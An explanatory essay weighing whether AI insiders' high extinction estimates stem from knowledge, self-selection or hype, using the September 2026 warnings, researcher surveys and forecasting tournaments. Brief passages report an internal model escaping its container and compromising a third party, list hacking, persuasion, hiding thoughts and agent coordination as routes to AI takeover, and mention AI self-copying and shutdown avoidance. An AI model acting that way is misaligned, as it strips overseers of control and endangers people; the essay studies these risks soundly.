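# Do insiders' high estimates of AI risk reflect knowledge, selection or hype?

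## The September 2026 warnings and three explanations for them

Many of the people who build or study advanced artificial intelligence say that it could kill everyone, and some of them put a probability on it. Specialists had discussed such estimates for years before a resignation brought them to a mass audience. On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left Anthropic, the company that makes the AI model Claude. He had spent three years, first at OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and then at Anthropic, working on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from an enormous body of text. He wrote on the social network X that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that he added, "This is not a marketing stunt", and then claimed that executives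 and senior researchers who choose sensible-sounding words for the press express fear in private. The post soon had over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

Coxon's complaint was narrower than the headlines suggested. He called the safety work at both companies too weak for the competitive pressure around it, but he did not call it fake, as Stanciuc (2026) pointed out in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*. He told CNN the next day that he was frightened by how fast AI is improving itself, according to TMZ's *Ex-Anthropic Researcher Jacob Coxon Explains Why He Exposed A.I. Fears* (2026); he did not think that today's models could end civilisation. Coxon also contrasted his two employers, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*.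 He wrote that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", while Anthropic's staff understand them and race anyway because they think any rival would be less careful.

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed within hours. Alignment is the work of making AI systems act in line with human goals and values. He put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, and added that "we do not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence", meaning AI far more capable than people. According to Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, he too considers the risk from existing models low, but worries about later systems that improve themselves. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic safety team, gave no number but wrote that "the more senior the employee,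 the more concerned they are".

Employees of several of the companies had already expressed unease in July 2026 by signing *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. It carried 1,171 names at one count and over 1,300 by September. The signers included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. The statement warns of "a real risk" that AI capabilities will race beyond anyone's ability to understand or control the resulting systems. It contains no probability and does not mention extinction, so signing it expresses a fear of losing control but does not imply agreement with Hubinger's estimate, which is a stronger claim.

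### What the numbers refer to

People in the field call such an estimate p(doom), meaning a person's stated probability that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe. An insider is someone who works or has worked at a company building the most advanced AI (a "frontier lab"). An AI safety researcher works mainly on preventing harm from advanced AI, and may or may not be an insider. Hubinger is both, while Coxon was an insider whose job was to make models more capable.

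More estimates came in the following weeks. Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, recorded a video for frominside.ai, a set of testimonials collected by the safety nonprofit Palisade Research. He put the chance of extinction at 10% or more and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, which carried a Reuters report of 29 September. Geoffrey Irving also took part. He had worked at OpenAI and DeepMind and then served as chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. On 3 October, Irving (2026) put the chance that "we all die" at about 50% in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who worked at Google until 2023, had already told the BBC on 9 September, the day after Coxon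 resigned, that 10% was a reasonable estimate for extinction, as Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) noted. Chivers (2026) reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board the same day, saw a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

| Speaker | Figure | Outcome | Time span | Condition or qualification | Source |
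|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger | more than 10% | AI kills all humans | next decade | none given | VandeHei and Allen |
| Nanda | at least 10% | human extinction | none reported | none reported | The Jerusalem Post |
| Irving | about 50% | everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | none for the deaths; human actions over the next 2 to 10 years decide the outcome | no claim to precision | Irving |
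| Hinton | 10%; earlier, 10–20% | human extinction | none reported | none reported | Zeteo; Axios |
| Amodei | 25% | things go "really, really badly" | none reported | from 2025 | Axios |
| Christiano | none | permanent loss of control, after which most people could die | none for this claim | if superintelligence comes without more robust alignment | Axios |

It is tempting to average the column of figures and announce that insiders put the risk at about a fifth. The result would mean nothing. Take the time span first. If the danger stayed at 10% in every decade, the chance of extinction within a century would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. Someone who says "10%" and means "ever" is therefore a good deal more hopeful than someone who says "10%" and means "by 2036", although the two sound alike. (The gap narrows if most of the danger falls in the next few years, which is roughly Irving's picture.)

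The estimates differ just as much in the outcomes they cover. A future that goes "really, really badly" need not involve extinction, so Amodei's 25% is at most an upper limit on his estimate of extinction. Christiano's claim is conditional, and turning it into a p(doom) requires two more numbers: the chance that someone builds superintelligence without better alignment, and the chance that everyone dies once control is lost. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose two people both accept his conditional claim at 90%. One puts the further chances at 50% and 30%, which gives 13.5%, and the other puts them at 20% and 5%, which gives 0.9%. Their estimates of doom differ fifteenfold even though they agree on everything Christiano asserted, and neither has yet counted other routes to catastrophe, such as people using AI to make biological weapons.

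The speakers also meant different things by their numbers. Hubinger and Nanda gave lower bounds. Irving gave 50% mainly to convey that basic disputes about AI remain open, and Axios observes that inside a lab 10% can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. Others gave no figure, so an average would leave them out. Jason Wolfe of OpenAI wrote that he did not know his probability of literal extinction, though he thought humanity would need luck to avoid all the bad outcomes. In a November lecture recounted in *Whatever the Odds* (Henry, 2026), Christiano told his audience to prepare whether they thought the probability was "50% or 5% or 90%". Some figures also changed in retelling. Maxwell reports Hubinger's "more than 10%" as 10% and adds the condition "without proper safeguards", which is not in Hubinger's post.

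The warnings show only that several well-placed people independently chose to say in public that the chance of everyone dying is at least one in ten. No calculation from their answers will give a better estimate than that.

### Three explanations and what each predicts

One possible explanation for insiders' high estimates is that they know things outsiders don't. They work with models months before the public sees them, and they read test results that companies do not publish. For this reason VandeHei and Allen, who had talked with dozens of insiders over several months, thought it "reckless not to take them seriously," though they acknowledged that nobody outside can check the warnings. If this explanation is right, people who have seen more of the evidence should be more worried, and the most worried people should also be good at forecasting things that can be scored, such as how fast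 AI improves.

Some of the comments that signers attached to *Pacing the Frontier* fit the first half of that prediction. Matthew Rahtz, an engineer at Google, wrote that after three years of evaluating AI capabilities he still found the recent pace "a shock". Stephanie Chan, a research scientist there, described being surprised every few months, however often she updated her predictions. This is what we would expect from people learning from evidence, but they are also admitting to repeated forecasting errors, and those errors were about the speed of progress, not the chance of extinction.

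A second explanation is selection, meaning that people who already feared AI took jobs where they could work on it. If so, they should have been worried before they entered the field, and working in it should have changed their views little. Christiano and Amodei co-wrote an influential paper on AI safety in 2016, five years before Amodei and others founded Anthropic, so their concern is older than any of the systems now causing alarm. Hubinger, Nanda and Irving, who gave the clearest figures of the season, all do safety research, which few people enter without some prior worry. Coxon's contrast between his employers, OpenAI and Anthropic, also supports this explanation. The two companies build models of similar power, so their staff see broadly similar evidence. If one workforce is nonetheless far more troubled, recruitment or office culture probably explains more of the difference than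 private knowledge does. But this contrast rests on one man's impression of two large companies.

The third explanation is hype. On this view, talk of doom serves the industry's money and status, because a product that might end the world must be powerful. If so, people should express more worry when it serves their commercial interests, and less in private and after they leave. The September testimony is mostly evidence against this. Coxon reported more fear in private than in public, and he was quitting the industry altogether. Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, confirmed that many researchers there believe they are building something that could kill everyone. But both are describing their own circles, and a researcher who moves from a lab to a safety nonprofit still has an interest in the matter, because the nonprofit also depends on people taking the danger seriously.

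All three explanations predict what Marks observed about seniority, which shows how hard it is to tell them apart using anecdotes. Senior staff see more of the evidence, as the knowledge explanation requires. At Anthropic, many of them also joined early, when the company was small and drew people who already cared about safety, which fits the selection explanation. And they tend to own more of the company, which fits the hype explanation.

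The three explanations can also be true together, because they answer different questions. Hype is about why insiders give high estimates, selection is about why they believe them, and knowledge bears on whether the estimates are right. A researcher might join a lab out of fear of AI, learn things there that deepen the fear, and speak up when it happens to suit the employer, but none of that would settle how large the danger is.

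The explanations determine how much the warning should change a listener's estimate of the danger. If a listener starts with a 20% probability that the danger is grave, the odds are 1 to 4. The warning multiplies those odds by the probability that insiders would issue it if the danger were grave, divided by the probability that they would issue it if the danger were slight. If they would be three times as likely to issue it in the grave case, the odds become 3 to 4, or a probability of about 43%. If recruitment and commercial interest would have produced the same warnings either way, the ratio is one and the probability stays at 20%. So if selection or hype fully explained the warnings, the insiders' testimony would not be evidence either way. That would not show that AI is safe, and the insiders' arguments would still need an answer.

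### Sincerity and expertise

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI companies, accepts Coxon's testimony but rejects the conclusion that AI will kill everyone. *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) defends Coxon against people who had called him a junior employee or a political operative. Marcus argues that Coxon spent about three years in the two companies and can speak to what their staff commonly think, and that Hubinger's reply corroborates him. But he is less inclined to credit those staff with expertise "about how the world works beyond their technical expertise". Even if a superintelligent machine had a motive to take over, he argues, someone would still have to explain how it would kill every human being. Marcus has never seen a sophisticated explanation, and he thinks the people who predict this outcome know nothing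 about how wars work.

Josh Marshall, in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, similarly asks where the probabilities come from. He suspects they come from a subculture that likes assigning odds to things nobody has a framework for. But he criticises the reflex, common among AI's critics that week, of dismissing the whole affair as a scare.

The best reply to Marcus begins by splitting the prediction into steps. For AI to kill everyone, developers must first build systems that surpass people, then fail to control those systems. The systems must then act against human interests and succeed completely. The first two steps are engineering questions, on which the staff of frontier labs are about as expert as anyone. When Hubinger admits that his company has no plan for aligning superintelligence, he is describing his own job. Outsiders can still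 dispute the insiders' views on these questions. In *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, Klainerman (2026) argues that systems that improve parts of their own machinery come nowhere near a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. He is right that nobody has demonstrated such an acceleration. But the insiders are forecasting what comes next, and the people running the research are better placed than a mathematician to judge how much of that research AI already does.

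Marcus's objection applies to the last step, total success. But the relevant expertise may not exist, because military historians study wars between humans and no discipline studies contests with an opponent that can outthink all humans. Irving's essay also addresses this step. As *Media Monitor* (2026) summarises it, the essay lists four skills that would suffice: hacking, persuasion, concealing thoughts from humans, and coordination between AI agents. He considers these very close to what companies deliberately train for. If he is right, people at the labs would be qualified to judge part of the question.

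Timothy Gowers, a mathematician from outside the field who had worried more about climate change, read up on AI risk after agreeing to advise a new safety institute. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) describes his earlier doubts as "layer-1 arguments", first thoughts that the field had answered in print long before. He points to a paper by Andrew Critch and Jacob Tsimerman that classifies the ways AI might kill everyone and gives example scenarios for each class. He also found *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book whose account of extinction Marcus finds weak, better than he had expected. Gowers did not arrive at a probability of extinction, and he remains too uncertain to urge any particular position.

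Marcus is partly right. Every p(doom) contains at least one factor that its author has no special skill in estimating, and an insider's 10% or 50% deserves less deference than the same person's view of whether current alignment methods work. But this lack of expertise weakens a confident "no" as much as a confident 50%, so Marcus's headline, which rules out extinction by 2030, needs support beyond the insiders' ignorance. He has some support, since he does not think superintelligence is here yet. But he presumes that it will come eventually, so he and the insiders disagree largely about dates and about that last step.

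## Surveys of AI researchers and the effect of who joins and who answers

Ordinary AI researchers seem to worry less about AI than the general public does, which is the opposite of what we would expect if insiders worried because of what they know. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026), a comparison of AI practitioners with the public, found that 33% of practitioners and 10% of the public had a favourable view of AI's long-term impact. In 2025 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, had found more optimism in both groups, at 56% of experts and 17% of the public. In both surveys, the specialists were about three times as likely as the public to be optimistic.

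The public also seems more worried than AI researchers about extinction specifically, not just about AI in general. When YouGov polled 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News in October 2025, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). "Somewhat likely" has no exact percentage, but few people would use it for a 5% chance, the usual median among AI researchers. Low expectations of the technology don't seem to explain why specialists are calmer. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median expert gave even odds that by 2030 AI would succeed 80% of the time at software tasks that take a human expert eight hours. The public's median date for the same milestone was 2037.

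### A 5% chance of extinction and a 3% share of worries

The figure of 5% comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016. For the 2023 round, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, gathered answers from 2,778 people who had published in the previous year at one of six leading AI venues. One question asked for the probability that AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The 1,321 people who saw that wording gave a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, as Kestin and Soares (2026) note in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. The mean is higher because a minority gave very high estimates, just as answers of 1, 2, 5, 13 and 60% have a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%.

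Depending on the wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents put the chance of such an outcome at 10% or more. So the number that made headlines in September 2026 was already common among ordinary researchers three years earlier. But Hubinger was talking about the death of every human within a decade, while the survey question also covered permanent disempowerment and set no date.

The answers are also unreliable. AI Impacts gave different versions of the question to different random groups. One narrower version covered only catastrophes that follow from losing control of AI, and another covered only the next hundred years. One of these two drew a median of 10%, twice the median for the broad question, although a part of a risk can't be more likely than the whole. Respondents also expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2047 but at every occupation only by 2116. AI Impacts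 acknowledges in its *FAQ* on method that experts' predictions are often inconsistent in this way. Zhang and colleagues had asked a similar question and found a lower median of 2%, according to AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).

It is perhaps more telling that the median was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers brought forward their date for machines that beat humans at every task by thirteen years, from 2060 to 2047. They apparently took the new models as evidence about the speed of progress, but the typical researcher did not take them as evidence about extinction. This counts against the simplest version of the knowledge explanation, in which seeing more capable systems makes people more afraid, although estimates can shift somewhat on either side of a round number without moving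 the median. AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2024, and the subtitle of *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* sums up the replies as "uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought". Those replies also predate the models behind the September warnings.

A survey by a team at University College London (UCL) gave a very different picture of the profession. For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers, in an open question, what one thing worried them most about AI. Only 3% named existential risk, meaning a threat to humanity's survival. *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, by Karanam, the team member who did most of the coding of the answers, lists the other worries. Malicious use was the most common at 10.6%, followed by misuse, misinformation and job losses. Another 4% named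 the alignment and control of AI, a worry related to existential risk, and the two together account for at most 7.4% of the 3,718 answers.

Both results can reflect researchers' sincere views. A researcher who puts the chance of extinction at 5% and is certain that criminals will use AI for fraud may name fraud as her biggest worry. She may even be an optimist. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, and 48% of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance to an extremely bad outcome. A question about the biggest worry doesn't count people who rank extinction second, so it doesn't support Karanam's headline conclusion that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat.

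The UCL answers cast some doubt on how firmly researchers hold their probabilities. A one-in-twenty chance that everyone dies is much worse than fraud, so if researchers really believed in it, one would expect more than 3% of them to mention it first. Many respondents probably gave a number because AI Impacts asked for one.

The UCL team did its fieldwork in the summer of 2024, before reasoning models arrived (Tech Brew, 2025), and opinion may have hardened since. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI. But that is a policy preference, and a researcher could hold it because of worries about job losses or cyberattacks.

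These surveys don't separate out the people who issued the warnings. Karanam found existential worry equally rare in industry and academia, and AI Impacts found a median estimate of at least 5% in both. "Industry" here includes anyone at any company who publishes on AI, so a few hundred alarmed employees at Anthropic would barely affect the results.

### Who answers, and what they are asked

Several researchers have accused AI Impacts of building alarm into its questions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take part. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that someone will eventually build a machine better than humans at everything. Tim van Erven of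 the University of Amsterdam took part but regretted it, because the questions mentioned extinction without any explanation of how it would happen. Other critics pointed out that some of the project's money came from funders linked to effective altruism, a philosophical movement that treats AI as one of the main threats to humanity.

About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted answered its survey. A commenter on Grace (2024), *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, suspected that many researchers who are unconcerned about AI had never opened it. This would be nonresponse bias, the distortion when people who answer a survey differ from those who do not.

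Nonresponse could plausibly halve the share of researchers who appear seriously worried. Suppose that researchers who put the risk at 10% or more were three times as likely to reply as everyone else. The 38–51% of respondents who gave such answers would then represent only 17–26% of the researchers contacted. Even if everyone who didn't reply would have answered below 10%, the share would be 6–8%, which is still more than a handful of researchers.

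Grace replies in the FAQ that a bias of even the moderate size is unlikely. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" without mentioning risk, so unconcerned researchers had no obvious reason to ignore it. AI Impacts also offered payment to attract people with no special interest in the topic. Of those who answered at least one question, 95% reached the last page, so few sceptics can have quit when extinction came up. Some of the imbalances she could measure would have lowered the survey's estimates of risk. For example, researchers who had studied in Asia as undergraduates replied less often than average but gave higher probabilities of catastrophe when they did. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* also reports that most groups responded at similar rates.

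Her best evidence comes from a question AI Impacts asked about how much thought respondents had given to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Those who answered "a little" or "very little" gave a median of 5%, the same as the whole sample. Activists who rushed to fill in the survey cannot have produced that number, because the median is the same without them.

This rules out the cruder accusation that a worried minority swamped the survey. It also weakens the case for trusting the estimate, a point Grace does not dwell on. If people who can barely remember thinking about superhuman AI give the same median as everyone else, the 5% does not come from expertise. It looks more like an educated person's guess in answer to a frightening question. Dietterich similarly doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis".

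An experiment by Karger and colleagues, which Grace discusses, adds to the doubt. Respondents who first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, gave extinction probabilities nearly a million times lower than others had. Grace answers that this is a single surprising result, and that someone who meant one in a million would type 0 or 1, not 5. Her reply seems right, though limited. She claims only that the survey refutes the common assumption that nobody who works in AI is worried about extinction, and rough guesses are enough for that.

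### Does learning raise worry, or does worry lead to reading?

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers with papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, along with about 100 doctoral students and some 20 of his LinkedIn contacts. He also wrote to safety researchers who had taken part in the Cambridge ERA:AI fellowship, which funded his study. He received 111 responses, a rate of about 10%.

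Safety researchers disagreed most with the statement that catastrophic risks from AI are overstated. On a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), they averaged 1.57, compared with 3.27 for academics and 3.57 for people in industry. Those who work on commercial products were again, if anything, the least worried, though there were few of them.

The safety researchers were fewer still. Field puts them at 9.3% of his sample, which would be about ten people, most of them from the one fellowship. His averages for this group are probably based on only seven people, since all nine are whole numbers divided by seven. In a group that small, one person switching from strong disagreement to strong agreement would have raised the 1.57 to 2.14. That would not have closed the gap, but seven people who mostly came through the same programme cannot represent safety researchers in general.

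Field then asked how well people knew the vocabulary of AI safety. One term was "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek certain things, such as their own survival, because those things help with almost any goal. Of all respondents, 63% had never heard of it or had only heard the name, as had 70% of academics. People who knew the term better were less inclined to call the risks overstated. Among those who knew little about "scalable oversight", the study of how to supervise AI more capable than its supervisors, 41% agreed that humans can always switch off a misbehaving AI, compared with 15% of those who knew the subject well.

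Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with the research rather than disagreement with it. If so, learning about the research raises worry, as the knowledge explanation requires. But familiarity and worry would also be correlated if worry led people to read. A student who becomes afraid of AI reads about it, learns the vocabulary and applies for a fellowship, while a student who finds the idea silly does none of this. Few people who think astrology is nonsense can explain what a trine is, but their ignorance isn't evidence for astrology, because people who dismissed a sound subject would be just as unfamiliar with its terms.

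The correlation is also weaker than Field's conclusion implies. Familiarity with instrumental convergence and the belief that risks are overstated correlate at −0.23, so one accounts for about 5% of the variation in the other. The fellows may explain part of this correlation. They are both well read in AI safety and worried, so adding them to a sample of academics would create some correlation even if there were none among the academics alone.

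An experiment can separate the two directions, and Field ran a small one. He randomly assigned each participant one of four short passages and had them rate the same statements before and after reading. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy, and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth, for comparison, was a *WIRED* article that did not mention existential risk. Worry rose slightly, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance.

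This study was too small and brief to show that arguments have no effect. Only 87 people got past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, and they spent a few minutes on a subject that safety researchers study for years. Longer exposure seems to have more effect, at least on newcomers. When Kestin and Soares polled 89 people before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard, nine of the 15 who had known little about the subject raised their estimates, while none of the ten self-described experts did. But the audience had chosen to hear a co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and their median estimate before the talk was already around 50%.

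### How sorting alone can produce a worried profession

Selection can create a wide gap between two groups' risk estimates. Suppose a class has 1,000 graduates, of whom 900 put the risk of catastrophe at 2% and 100 put it at 30%. Suppose also that 1% of the calm graduates and 40% of the worried ones go into AI safety, and that nobody changes their mind.

| Group | Put the risk at 2% | Put the risk at 30% | Average estimate |
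|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 graduates | 900 | 100 | 4.8% |
| The 49 who enter safety work | 9 | 40 | 24.9% |
| The 951 who do not | 891 | 60 | 3.8% |

In this example, safety researchers now give an average estimate more than six times that of their former classmates, though none of them has learned anything. If 49 graduates had instead entered safety research at random with an average estimate of 4.8%, and years of study had then raised it to 25%, a survey taken at the end would find the same high average. A researcher could tell the two explanations apart only by questioning people before they chose a career and again long afterwards. AI Impacts, the UCL team and Field all questioned people who had already chosen their careers.

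Selection continues after people are hired, but its direction is harder to predict. A safety researcher who stops believing in the danger has little reason to stay, so departures should make safety teams more worried over time. On teams that make models more capable, frightened people are the ones with reason to leave. Coxon did so, and his resignation presumably left Anthropic's pretraining staff slightly less worried on average. Selection happens a third time when people choose whether to answer a survey, as in the dispute over AI Impacts.

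Selection also affects the arguments. People who find the case for AI doom absurd usually return to other work, while those who find it convincing may spend a career improving it and answering objections. After twenty years, the case for worry will be long, detailed and well defended, and the case against will consist largely of first reactions. A newcomer who reads both sides fairly will then tend to come away more worried. Gowers found that researchers had answered his early doubts long ago, but he would probably have found this whether or not the answers were any good.

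Learning and selection are hard to separate, because a person can become worried through honest study of a reading list that selection shaped. Able sceptics could correct the imbalance by spending years on the opposing case, but few have a motive to do so. Until they do, the imbalance is a reason to give less weight to the feeling that one side always wins the argument, though each argument still has to be judged on its merits.

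Evidence of selection also doesn't show which estimate is right. The table of graduates would be the same whether the true risk were 2%, which would make the safety researchers far too worried, or 30%, which would make nearly everyone else far too relaxed. Averaging the whole class, which gives 4.8%, undoes the sorting but counts every graduate's estimate equally. If the worried hundred had reached 30% by studying the question while the rest had barely considered it, the class average would be a worse guide than the specialists' 25%.

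Selection also affects ordinary AI research. People who think AI is likely to kill everyone have an obvious reason not to build it, so the field attracts and keeps those who think it safe. Kestin and Soares raise the possibility that career choice biased the estimates of AI Impacts' respondents downwards. In the example, the average falls from 4.8% among all the graduates to 3.8% among those who remain after the 49 leave for safety work. A critic who dismisses the safety researchers' numbers because worried people take such jobs should therefore be just as wary of the 5% from the wider field, where selection probably lowers the estimate.

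## Forecasting contests and whether insiders know more

Staff at frontier labs see some evidence before anyone else. OpenAI spent six months on safety research and testing before it released GPT-4, so its employees knew what the model could do months before outsiders did. Lab staff also learn of failures first. According to Field's *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* (2026), in July 2026 a model that OpenAI used only internally broke out of its container, the sealed environment meant to confine it, and compromised a third party. Staff can also measure how much AI speeds up their own research. Anthropic reports that its engineers write eight times as many lines of code as they would without AI tools, though it doubts that this makes them eight times as productive.

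All of this is now public, which makes it harder to explain insiders' worry by secret evidence. If the secrets last only months, outsiders should catch up whenever a company releases a model, and the gap in worry should never exceed what a few months of progress could justify. The explanation would be stronger if companies stopped releasing their best models. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked 25 researchers what companies would do with models that can speed up AI research. Of the 20 who gave a clear answer, ten expected companies to keep them internal and four expected a public release. A company that sells such a model helps its competitors and gives up computing power it could use for its own research.

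### Private evidence or shared culture

The interviews took place in August and September 2025. Seven of the 25 interviewees worked at frontier labs, four used to work at one, and nine were academics. The main subject was an "intelligence explosion", in which AI repeatedly designs better AI until the process no longer needs people. Twenty of the 25 considered the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but academics were more doubtful about explosive growth. Lab staff mostly saw a clear path from current systems to automated researchers, while academics more often expected obstacles that only a conceptual breakthrough would remove, such as the difficulty of teaching a model to recognise which new ideas are worth pursuing.

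The interviewees explained this divide in the same three ways that people explain insiders' warnings. Some said that believers leave academia for the labs, others that lab staff see the progress first-hand, and others that labs exaggerate because they answer to investors. A former lab researcher gave the best case for first-hand experience. He said that people inside the labs remember what AI could do two and four years ago, and the objections critics raised then that turned out to be false.

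That is real knowledge, but little of it is secret, since an academic could read the same old objections and try the same released models. Labs and universities differ more obviously in what people can comfortably say. Lab staff reported that their leaders bring up self-improving AI and encourage discussion of it, while a doctoral student said that academics who raise it risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". These cultures could distort judgement in opposite directions.

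Former lab employees offer a rough test of whether inside experience explains the labs' confidence, because they had that experience but have left the labs' culture. Their views on the path to automated research were mixed, unlike those of current staff, which suggests that experience alone doesn't produce the confidence. But there were only four of them, and they may have left because they had doubts. The whole sample is also weak, because only 25 of 182 invited researchers agreed to take part, and Field and colleagues found ten of those through personal contacts and recommendations. They didn't ask anyone for a probability of extinction, so the divide they describe is about the speed of progress.

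### The 2022 tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, was the largest attempt to have specialists and good forecasters debate extinction. Its 169 participants were experts on various threats to humanity and superforecasters, who have a record of accurate predictions but usually no special knowledge of the subject. The organisers classified experts by their publications and work history, not by their access to a lab's confidential information. The tournament therefore tests whether specialist knowledge of AI raises worry, which is a broader question than whether access to unreleased models does.

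The organisers could not wait until 2100 to pay participants for accurate forecasts, so for long-range questions they used "reciprocal scoring", in which participants also predicted what the other experts and superforecasters would answer and earned more if they predicted well. Participants could also win prizes for persuasive written arguments. They revised their forecasts in teams over four stages, and each team wrote up the main arguments on both sides.

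Rose Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports the median answers on whether AI would cause human extinction or reduce the population below 5,000.

| Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |

The experts' figure for 2100 is about eight times the superforecasters', so specialists were indeed more worried. But they were nowhere near the estimates of September 2026. Hubinger's "more than 10%" within a decade is at least nine times what the median expert gave for a period of 28 years. (The tournament closed a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and some of those experts would surely answer differently now.)

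Few participants changed their minds during four months of argument. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that they looked for evidence that confirmed their views, especially on distant questions, where they would not soon be proved wrong. The people most worried about AI gave extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and they overestimated how worried everyone else was. This pattern is awkward for the knowledge explanation, since someone who worries because she can see where AI is heading ought to have distinctive expectations about the next few years as well. She could coherently reply that calm and worried forecasters should agree until AI surpasses people, because the danger begins only then, but in that case her near-term forecasts can't show that she is right.

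In comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, several participants blamed the deadlock on the format. One recalled that his team was a dozen mostly anonymous usernames and that replies often took over a week, by which time he had forgotten the question. Experts also dropped out more often than superforecasters (51% against 19%).

### What the two sides disagree about

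The institute then ran a smaller, more intensive version, which it published in 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. In April and May 2023 it brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI. It found the eleven "concerned" participants, all domain experts, through the effective altruism community and the staff of Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. The eleven sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic worked for 80 hours and the median concerned participant for 31.

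The concerned group's median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 fell from 25% at the start to 20% at the end, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. (A catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.) The sceptics had little to do with the concerned group's small drop. Six of its members lowered their estimates, and three of those six attributed the change to the attention AI had begun to get from politicians and the public after GPT-4. Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain why they still disagreed.

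The participants' main task was to find cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would do most to change their minds. One of the best was whether METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, or a similar group would find that AI had abilities such as copying itself and avoiding being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical concerned participant and a typical sceptic only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Progress in many AI capabilities did not seem to be a strong crux. Both groups already expected AI to outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100, with the sceptics putting the probability at 90% and the concerned group at 88%.

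The two groups disagreed about when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, with a median estimate of 2045 in the concerned group and 2450 among the sceptics. But they gave similar odds, 40% and 30%, that at least one of several terrible outcomes would occur within the next thousand years. These outcomes included extinction and large falls in population or well-being. The sceptics reasoned that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned participants pointed to the large mammals that died out on most continents after humans arrived, and they were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps.

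Hardly any of this depends on information that a lab could be hiding. The exception is evidence that AI systems seek power or resist shutdown. The sceptics said that theory had not changed their views but demonstrations of such behaviour would, and a lab would probably see those demonstrations first.

### Are superforecasters neutral?

One superforecaster argued in the comments on the institute's summary that if careful people with no particular bias spend many hours on a complicated argument and remain unconvinced, the argument is probably weak. Another commenter objected that the institute had picked these sceptics for their scepticism. That is true of the 2023 project, but the institute did not pick the superforecasters of 2022 for their views on AI, and four months of debate did not change their minds either.

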